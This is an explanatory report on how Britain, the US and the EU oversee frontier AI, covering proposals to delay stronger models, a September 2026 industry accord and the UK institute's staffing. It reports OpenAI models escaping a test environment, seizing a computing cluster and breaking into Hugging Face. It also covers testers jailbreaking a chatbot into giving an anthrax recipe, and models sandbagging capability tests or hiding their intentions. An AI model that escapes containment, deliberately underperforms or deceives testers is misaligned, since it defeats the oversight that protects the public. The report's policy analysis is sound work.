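# Government capacity to oversee more capable AI systems

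## What does it take for a government to oversee advanced AI?

In overseeing advanced AI, public officials try to learn what the most capable models can do, and step in when a model looks too dangerous to leave to its maker. This work is new. Britain announced its institute for it in November 2023, the United States founded one the same year, and the European Union's regulator could not enforce its rules on such models until August 2026. Some proposals would impose a capacity condition, which would bar stronger models until specified government capacities exist. To judge such a rule, one needs to know which capacities oversight requires besides a law.

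### Frontier models and the companies that make them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The frontier models of 2023 no longer qualify, and in 2026 the term covers the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and, working as an agent, operate a computer through many steps without help. A drug regulator knows which disease a pill is meant to treat, but an official assessing a frontier model has no comparable list of intended uses to check it against.

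Companies build these models in two broad stages. In pre-training, engineers feed a neural network a vast body of text, code and images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior) until the network is good at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, the company refines the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its parameters based on the score for each attempt. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Engineers don't program the model's abilities directly, so even the company has to discover them by testing, and it can miss some.

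Companies test a model both during and after training. Staff run standard sets of problems, try to trick the model into misbehaving, and probe the filters meant to block dangerous requests. Some companies also let outsiders, including government testers, examine a model before its release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. A company may use a model internally for a while, then open it to a few partners, then sell access over the internet while keeping the parameters on servers it controls. Or it may publish the parameters, making the model "open-weight". Anyone with enough computing power can then run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a matter of months. When Britain's AI Security Institute compared their skill at cyberattacks, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models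 released four to seven months earlier.

At each of these steps, the company knows more than any government. It holds the training data, the unreleased versions and the logs of what customers do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, attributes the gap partly to competition, since companies keep what they know about frontier capabilities secret from one another. Information that becomes public tends to circulate among specialists rather than between government departments, and policymakers get infrequent briefings that are "high-level and sanitized".

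Even the best-placed government testers have incomplete information about the models they test. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute receive no information about how companies train the top models. The institute itself claims "privileged access to their development approaches". These accounts don't quite match, but companies probably choose to show the institute a fair amount, and it has no right to see the rest.

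Two episodes from 2026 illustrate the effects of the gap in government capacity. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it kept from the general public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. According to IFP, which was arguing for a bigger testing budget, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. CISA, the agency that defends American infrastructure against cyberattack, still had no access to the model weeks later, which is a serious failing whatever one thinks of the budget. Then in July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from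 a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### State capacity and its parts

State capacity is what a government can actually do, as distinct from what its laws allow. A country can have a strict tax code, for example, and still collect very little tax. The capacity to oversee frontier models has five parts: expertise, access to the models, money and computing power, legal authority, and the ability to act in time.

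To oversee advanced AI, a government needs experts who can design tests and interpret the results. IFP points out that a model often performs at its best only after testers have tried different tools and set-ups around it, and that testers may have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to learn whether it failed a question or the question was faulty. The government needs access to the model, preferably before customers have it, and legal authority to demand what companies would prefer not to give. It also needs money for the experts and the chips that run the tests. Funding varies a good deal between governments. The American center's yearly allocation is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

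Lists of what governments need to oversee advanced AI tend to leave out speed, perhaps because no budget line or statute corresponds to it. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that the pace of the technology relative to that of governments keeps her up at night. The British institute published test findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. CISA was still waiting for access weeks after that, even though Anthropic is based in the United States.

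To oversee advanced AI, a government needs expertise, access to models, computing power, legal authority and the ability to act quickly, and a dangerous model can be released if any one of these is missing. Suppose that two days before a company plans to release a model, a government tester finds that the model, working alone, can break into the control systems of water utilities. If the one person who understood water systems had left for industry in the spring, nobody would have built the test. Without access, the tester would have found the problem a week later, when customers already had the model. With too little computing power, the tester might have run twenty attempts when two thousand were needed, and the model might have failed to break in all twenty times. Without legal authority, an official could only ask for a delay, and the company could refuse because a rival was about to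 launch. Even with that authority, the government would act too late if the order needed approval from a committee that next met in ten days.

Companies sometimes restrict their own models without being ordered to, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Xander Davies, who leads a British team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, told The New York Times that when his team reports a hole in a company's safeguards, the company tries to fix it and reports back. So a government that has experts but no power to compel companies can still make models safer. But it can't count on a company's cooperation when delay would be expensive and the company disagrees about the danger.

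A regulator may also be entitled to inspect a model but have nobody free to do it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when the EU's powers over those models took effect.

### What the capacity is for

A government needs these resources for four functions: understanding models, testing them, learning of incidents, and halting deployments.

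Before a government considers any particular model, it needs to understand the whole field, and to follow it, including foreign and open-weight models, closely enough to answer the questions ministers will ask. IFP gives some examples: how far American companies lead Chinese ones, whether foreign models contain hidden backdoors, and how capable an open-weight model must be before it poses an unacceptable biological risk.

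Testing is narrower and more hands-on. In a session that The New York Times watched in May 2026, four British experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Officials learn from such a result that one system's safeguards failed against one method, and the company learns of a specific flaw to fix.

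Tests can't catch every problem, so a government also has to learn what goes wrong inside companies and after release. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two ways of doing this. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. The difference matters for near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because a company has strong reasons to leave them out of the information it shares.

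To halt a deployment, a government needs halt power, the legal authority to order a company to withhold, restrict or withdraw a model. Governments have rarely used it, though the United States forced two deployed Anthropic models offline in June 2026. This function depends most on law and speed, but it needs the others as well, because officials who haven't tested a model can only guess how dangerous it is.

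### The three main bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organization inside the government. Its website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which makes it answerable to ministers. It can also address the Prime Minister directly, as it did when it wrote to Andy Burnham in November 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). It has no power to regulate or compel anyone.

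That arrangement has come under strain. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute relies on companies' cooperation for early access to their models, and companies are less comfortable giving that access to a tester that might one day enforce rules against them.

The American counterpart, CAISI, is a small testing center within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It formally answers to the head of NIST, who is also its acting director. But in October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to White House officials instead. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot compel them either.

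CAISI has had three names in three years. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) announced that it would stay where it was. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. That was mostly right, although IFP notes that the new mandate put more weight on national security and foreign AI. The third name came out of President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". Hendrix (2026) sets out the history of his campaign against it in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence",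 and by mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In this official usage the phrase means AI, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human.

Neither renaming gave the center power over companies. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the center's first task as being industry's "primary point of contact" in government, in nearly the same words as in 2025. The duties listed there include unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but also guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

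Wider federal policy on frontier models is voluntary as well. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers of these models may, but need not, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA in charge of designing the scheme, in consultation with the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent.

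The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and answers to it. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and is the only one of the three bodies that can compel compliance. The Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and applies in phases, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Makers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training content, and makers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers such as cyberattack and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

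Those duties applied from August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and fine (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) goes through the powers article by article. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents. If the documents are not enough, or if the office's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code. Article 93 provides remedies ranging from an instruction to reduce a risk to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet,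 Google's parent, above 9 billion euros.

Before using Article 92 or 93, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. EU competition law works in much the same way, and most disputes will probably end at this stage. But on 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) took this to be the first public mention of recall in connection with specific incidents. Such an order would take a model off the European market but would not stop the company from running it in California.

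## Should stronger models wait until governments can oversee them?

Few of the well-known plans for restraining AI strictly require stronger models to wait until governments can oversee them. Some would instead stop work on stronger models until scientists agree that it is safe. Others would give governments new powers over AI companies but let them release stronger models while officials are still learning to use those powers. One way to compare the plans is by what happens to a new model if the government isn't ready to examine it.

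### What the proposals ask for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence from being built, has proposed the longest halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), a little less than some well-known 2025 models needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need official approval and monitoring.

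This halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues don't set firm terms for ending it, but they suggest that alignment research (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend) should first have years of proven success and a consensus that its methods will work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. The controls and monitoring depend on government capacity, while the other conditions depend on scientific progress.

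Governments, though, mostly lack the abilities they would need to start such a hold. They would have to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and station inspectors in data centers. They would also have to monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people skilled enough to do the banned research. A follow-up study, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists 28 possible ways to check on the research alone.

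The treaty gives concrete form to the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. It sets no condition about government capacity. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, gives institutions a larger role in its three-phase plan. Countries would first pass laws and create agencies to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build a lasting international oversight system, and only after that develop the science for powerful AI under human control, including reliable ways to measure what an AI system can do.

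The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan in July 2026 that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It then published *How to pace the US frontier*, which lists options for the United States alone, in rising order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until measures are in place that allow training to resume. None of these plans comes much closer to making stronger models wait until governments can oversee them.

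Training would then restart under quotas. Companies might have to reserve 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. If the research has to be published, officials don't need to distinguish it from work on capabilities, which the group thinks a regulator would find very difficult. Auditors with as much access as a privileged employee would check the figures, and the government would learn to measure models well enough to adjust the quotas. Alternatively, the government could let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The hardest option is a legal limit on the risk each company may take, for which the government would need assessors who can quantify the chance of catastrophe.

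The group was responding to "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by employees of the leading AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the employees wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. IFP, the Washington think tank, examined the statement's reasoning and also concluded that this capacity should come before any slowdown. It wants Congress to give CAISI, the American testing center, at least $84 million a year, and industry and government to build a data center whose activity outsiders can fully verify. It also wants experts to define in advance which kinds of automated AI research (AI working to improve AI) pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move people and chips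 into applications or safety work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asks for the fullest set of government capacities. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that federal teams test the models of any developer that has used at least 10²⁶ FLOP on one model and spent $100 million on training in the past year. A separate team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, would inspect the developer's safety practices. ARI also wants dedicated funding and hiring authority for this work, prompt incident reports, quarterly filings on how far each company has automated its research, and an emergency power to halt development or release. The plan does not delay models until the examiners are in place, but it does delay the use of private auditors, who may take over examinations in a given area of risk only after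 the regulator certifies that enough qualified auditors are available.

Anthropic's plan would require less of the government. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airplanes. It calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for a government power to block models that fail. The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would require companies to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage and report critical incidents within 15 days. A government agency could "ideally" do the evaluator's job, but the framework doesn't require it to. In one version, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant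 danger, and not on its own assessment of the risk. The system could therefore work with a weak agency, as long as the private evaluators are good.

Licensing is a relatively old idea in this field. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Jade Leung and others, discussed it, and Scher and colleagues cite that paper as a case for having governments tightly regulate and license AI development. Leung is now the British institute's chief technology officer.

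OpenAI's plan would let companies release stronger models even if the government isn't ready to evaluate them. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has abilities no company can replicate, such as access to classified intelligence and expertise in chemical and biological defense, and so proposes a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the company could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". OpenAI's deadline would therefore put the burden of an unready government on the public, whereas a capacity condition would put it on the company.

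Congress has shown more interest in building the government's capacity to oversee AI than in setting conditions on the deployment of stronger models. A draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would authorize $100 million for CAISI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the bill would require companies to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks but would not require government approval before deployment.

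### The argument in premises

The case for a capacity condition rests on four claims:

1. Stronger models bring serious risks that companies will not manage adequately alone.
2. Governments cannot manage those risks now.
3. Governments could learn to manage them within a hold of feasible length.
4. Waiting that long would cost less than going ahead unprepared.

If all four hold, stronger models should wait.

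Good evidence supports the claim about companies. IFP recounts that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had worked together and had first taken over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. Anthropic and the British institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents. Companies sometimes restrain themselves, as OpenAI did on 28 September when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But they can change their safety commitments whenever they like, and Amodei no longer thinks that disclosure rules are enough. He has an interest here, since a company that already pays for safety work gains when its rivals have to pay too. The size of the risk is much less certain. IFP calls the dangers of automated research plausible but hard to evaluate, and notes that in August 2026 the research group Epoch AI still saw no recent speedup in the growth of AI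 capabilities.

Governments seem able to order a slowdown now, but they mostly can't judge which models are dangerous or when it is safe to let a company continue. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government forced it offline in June, and that the results apparently had little influence on the decision. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could impose a crude slowdown today with almost no preparation, which seems right, because an official can order a company to stop training without knowing any virology. A country could therefore start a hold before it knew how to end one sensibly.

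The claim that governments could learn to oversee stronger models in time is the weakest of the four. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. Britain's institute, the strongest government tester, has had three years to build up and still has no legal powers.

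A hold on stronger models would also weaken over time if it limited only computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is below the level at which MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips, although its drafters call research limits "normally a bad idea".

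A hold on stronger models would let officials develop tests while the models' abilities stayed the same. The length of software task that models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months, according to the figures IFP uses. At that rate, an agency that spent two years building its tests without a hold would face models able to handle tasks about eleven times as long as when it started. Nobody has tried a hold, so any estimate of its benefit is a guess, but a year or two of it would probably help a testing agency considerably more than the same time without one.

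Weighing the harm of waiting against the harm of going ahead depends on numbers that nobody can measure. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far beyond what people accept in nuclear power or any other industry. If one accepts that figure, the harm from a long wait looks small by comparison. IFP puts more weight on what a slowdown would delay, including new medicines and economic growth. How much a hold would delay them depends on its terms, and most of these plans would leave existing models in use. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which unrestrained development carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover and good risk limits cut it to 40 percent. With three companies, that is a risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month. (American aviation rules, for comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure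 per flight hour.) The group chose these figures for illustration and says it is highly uncertain about them.

A capacity condition should be judged by how much risk a well-prepared government would remove, not by the total risk. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because they think regulators don't know how to align advanced AI any better than companies do. If they are right, even excellent inspectors would mostly be inspecting things that nobody understands, and models should wait for the science instead. If the risks are small, there is no reason to wait. A capacity condition makes most sense for dangers that are serious enough to justify a delay and that good testers could catch. Plausible examples include models that can help people make biological weapons or hack into power stations, but probably not a superintelligence that hides its intentions from its testers.

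### Objections and replies

A hold tied to government capacity might never end, because in the United States Congress decides how much capacity there is. Transformer reports that when lawmakers tried to raise CAISI's funding in June, they ran into a $20 million ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations. If a law had made stronger models wait for the $84 million agency that IFP wants, opponents of AI could have prolonged the hold by refusing to fund the agency. A president who wanted faster AI development could also end the hold early by declaring a weak agency ready. The usual remedy is an expiry date. ARI's whole scheme lapses after nine years unless Congress renews it, with official reviews beforehand, and a hold could lapse in the same way after one or two years. That would keep the hold from lasting forever, but if the agency were still weak when the hold expired, the country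 would be back with OpenAI's deadline.

Another worry is that regulators learn only by handling the models they regulate. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 even Anthropic could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. An agency that spends a hold preparing for imagined dangers may prepare for the wrong ones. But a hold on release needn't keep models away from official testers. British testers already work on models that the public can't yet use, and they would go on learning during such a hold. A ban on training would leave them no new models to study. It would protect people more than a hold on release, though, because unreleased models can also do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Scher and colleagues want to stop before training for that reason, since once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of others.

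Some historical evidence supports the view that governments build capacity only after a shock. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, and then "some scary thing happens" and there is suddenly great interest in "beefing up CAISI". If so, asking for the capacity beforehand is futile. IFP replies that an unprepared government will respond badly to a shock, and gives the proposed ban on AI data centers as an example. Nobody can work out good answers in an afternoon to some of the questions an emergency would raise. *The scramble*, an essay on how a president might handle an emergency meeting about AI, lists several, such as how much extra time the country needs and how likely it is to lose control of the systems.

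This reply is a good defense of preparation but a weaker defense of a capacity condition, because Congress would have to pass the condition before the shock, when the argument assumes few members care. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state AI bills failed, and that those that became law were modest and close to what companies already did. A condition might itself create some political will, because companies waiting to release a model would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger agency. According to ABC News, OpenAI has already asked policymakers to put more money into CAISI, even though no hold on releases is in place.

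Another objection to waiting is that foreign rivals would not wait. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The AI Futures Project answers that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and would have less advanced models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. The group would also loosen its limits if China sped up. IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to lengthen the American lead and allow more time to manage the risks. These replies make a hold of some months look feasible, but not one of many years, which would need China's agreement. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but President Trump played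 down any wider cooperation, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

Finally, a state strong enough to halt AI may abuse that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described the June order against Anthropic as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Several of the plans try to guard against such abuse. Under ARI's plan, only senior officials in named posts could issue an emergency order. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic suggests making the agency sue for every remedy. The AI Futures Project observes that a quota on computing power is harder to abuse because it applies to all frontier companies equally, whereas a judgment about one company's risk can serve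 as a pretext for punishing it.

Scher and colleagues reply more broadly that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That argument persuades only those who expect superintelligence soon. A more practical answer is that the American government already stops models without a proper procedure. In August 2026 ARI wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A statute that limits officials' powers might leave them less room for abuse than they have now.

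### A date, a list or a rising standard

A hold on stronger models needs a rule for ending it, and the simplest is a fixed date, such as the AI Futures Project's 2040. A date is clear and officials can't manipulate it, but an agency may be no more ready when it arrives than it was before, or may have been ready for years. The group also identifies a related weakness in simple slowdowns. If companies devote a constant small share of their computing power to research, most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research.

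Congress could require a fixed list of capacities, such as a certain number of qualified testers, guaranteed access to models before release, a working system of incident reports and a legal power to halt. Such a list would at least address the government's ability to oversee models. The best evidence against fixed lists is Amodei's account of Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. He says that when a company sets rigid requirements for future models, ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A law is much harder to amend than a company's policy. A list also encourages agencies to meet the requirements without becoming more capable, since they can hire the required number of testers without hiring good ones.

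Requirements that rise with capability avoid some of this. ARI's regulator would reset the safety standards at regular intervals and could never reduce protection, and IFP's thresholds would take effect only if companies reached them. Both plans place the rising duties on companies, but a capacity condition would have to place them on the government too. For instance, before any company trained a model that could plan a cyberattack on its own, officials would need a laboratory that could test for that ability and a tested procedure for stopping the model's release.

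Such a rule depends on measuring capability well, which is a capacity governments have little of. The amount of computation is easy to count, but it becomes a worse guide to capability each year as methods improve. Capability tests are more direct, but companies could game them by training a model to do badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested skill and reviewing the company's research records. A government that can do all this already meets much of any sensible condition for allowing stronger models.

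### The pact of September 2026

The United States has chosen a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI industry leaders signed an accord at the White House. The industry signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

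The accord has four voluntary steps. Companies are to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor check whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems, presumably in response to the summer's break-ins. The signers say it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Some of the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

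None of the reported steps requires a government body to test anything, and the external auditor reports its findings to the company's own directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

External audits could still help. An auditor with real access might find a weakness that the company's staff had missed, and directors who have read the auditor's report will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But a company breaks no law by ignoring its auditor. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", given the recent hacking incidents. The June executive order on voluntary testing involves the government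 more directly. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order also tells federal agencies to develop tests of models' hacking abilities and to set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

Little is known about how anyone will monitor the accord. Trump said at the signing that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee it. Nearly six weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News reported that the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies. The White House did not answer ABC's specific questions about CAISI, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

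## How fast have government AI safety institutes grown?

In June 2023, Britain's technology department had roughly 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. The institute that grew out of the department now has more than 100 technical staff, while the American center has grown far less. The British institute is one of the largest and best-funded bodies of its kind, so its growth gives a fair idea of how much capacity a willing government could build during a hold of a year or two.

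### Britain's first year

The British institute had funding before it had more than one specialist on staff. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of funding, according to Computer Weekly. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June, the only specialist was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join the department two months earlier. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak personally backed the project. He met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year, and later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them.

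Hogarth at first measured the team by its total years of experience rather than its headcount. Rajkumar had three years at the frontier of AI. After 11 weeks of hiring, the team, which ministers had just renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, claimed more than 50 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The total reached 150 by the end of October, according to Hogarth (2023), and 168 by January, when Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called it the team's core performance measure. It's an odd measure, because five veterans can have as much combined experience as thirty recent graduates, and the total rises even when nobody joins, since 23 people who stay for a year add 23 years.

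In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a longer-term body with a larger mission. Nine leading AI companies agreed there to let governments test their next models before and after release. Hogarth's February 2024 report gives the first useful headcount, 23 technical researchers, and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number above 30 on 20 May and announced an office in San Francisco. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that the team had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary.

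### Has the British institute stopped growing?

The technical staff have at least quadrupled since February 2024, but the published figures show no growth since March 2026. The last column of this table gives the doubling time implied by each figure and the one before it, treating "over 30" as 30 and "over 100" as 100.

| Date | Technical staff | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | |
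| 5 February 2024 | 23 | under 2 months |
| 20 May 2024 | over 30 | about 9 months |
| March 2026 | over 100 | about 13 months |
| 12 October 2026 | more than 100 | no visible growth |

The first doubling time means little, since almost any team grows quickly from a single person. The flat stretch in 2026 matters more. In March, the AI Security Institute claimed on its website that it had "over 100 technical staff" and was "scaling quickly", and the wording was the same in November. In between, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister, gave the number as "more than 100 technical specialists".

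"Over 100" technical staff is a minimum that would be true of 101 people or 190, so the institute may have grown without changing the phrase. But it doesn't seem to be hiring fast enough for rapid growth. The AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings in October 2026, and at least four were "expressions of interest", a label employers normally use to collect names when they have no particular post to fill. Eight hires would enlarge the technical staff by less than a tenth, before subtracting anyone who left.

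However, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's director at the time, described a team that had kept growing through that year. Growth has most likely slowed to well below its 2024 pace. It is impossible to tell from a minimum whether growth has stopped, but an exact number in the institute's next annual review would settle the question.

The labels also differ. Hogarth's figure is for "technical researchers", whereas the newer ones are for "technical staff" (the website) and "technical specialists" (the minister). If the newer labels include software engineers whom Hogarth left out, the true growth since 2024 is smaller than the table suggests. If the institute passed 100 long before March 2026, it grew faster at first and has stayed near that size for longer.

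People often confuse total staff with technical staff. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which can't be the whole institute if more than 100 are technical. IFP assumes in its costings that there are six to ten technical people for each support worker, a ratio it describes as in line with the British institute's. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would mean about 110 to 117 people, and more once policy staff are included. The newspaper therefore probably reported the number of technical staff as the total.

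### What Britain spends

The government's June 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* includes the sum in a settlement for the financial years 2026/27 to 2029/30. Spread evenly over those four years, that is £60 million a year.

The AI Security Institute's *About* page instead gives £66 million per financial year. The page is recent, since it lists Jade Leung as vice-chair, a role she took up on 23 September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The yearly amounts may be uneven, or some of the money may come from outside the settlement. The difference is too small to affect any comparison with other countries.

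The New York Times compared a much larger figure, £360 million of government money, with the roughly $10 million that CAISI would receive in 2026. At about £60 million a year, £360 million must be a total over several years, so comparing it with one year of CAISI's funding makes the gap look several times wider than it is.

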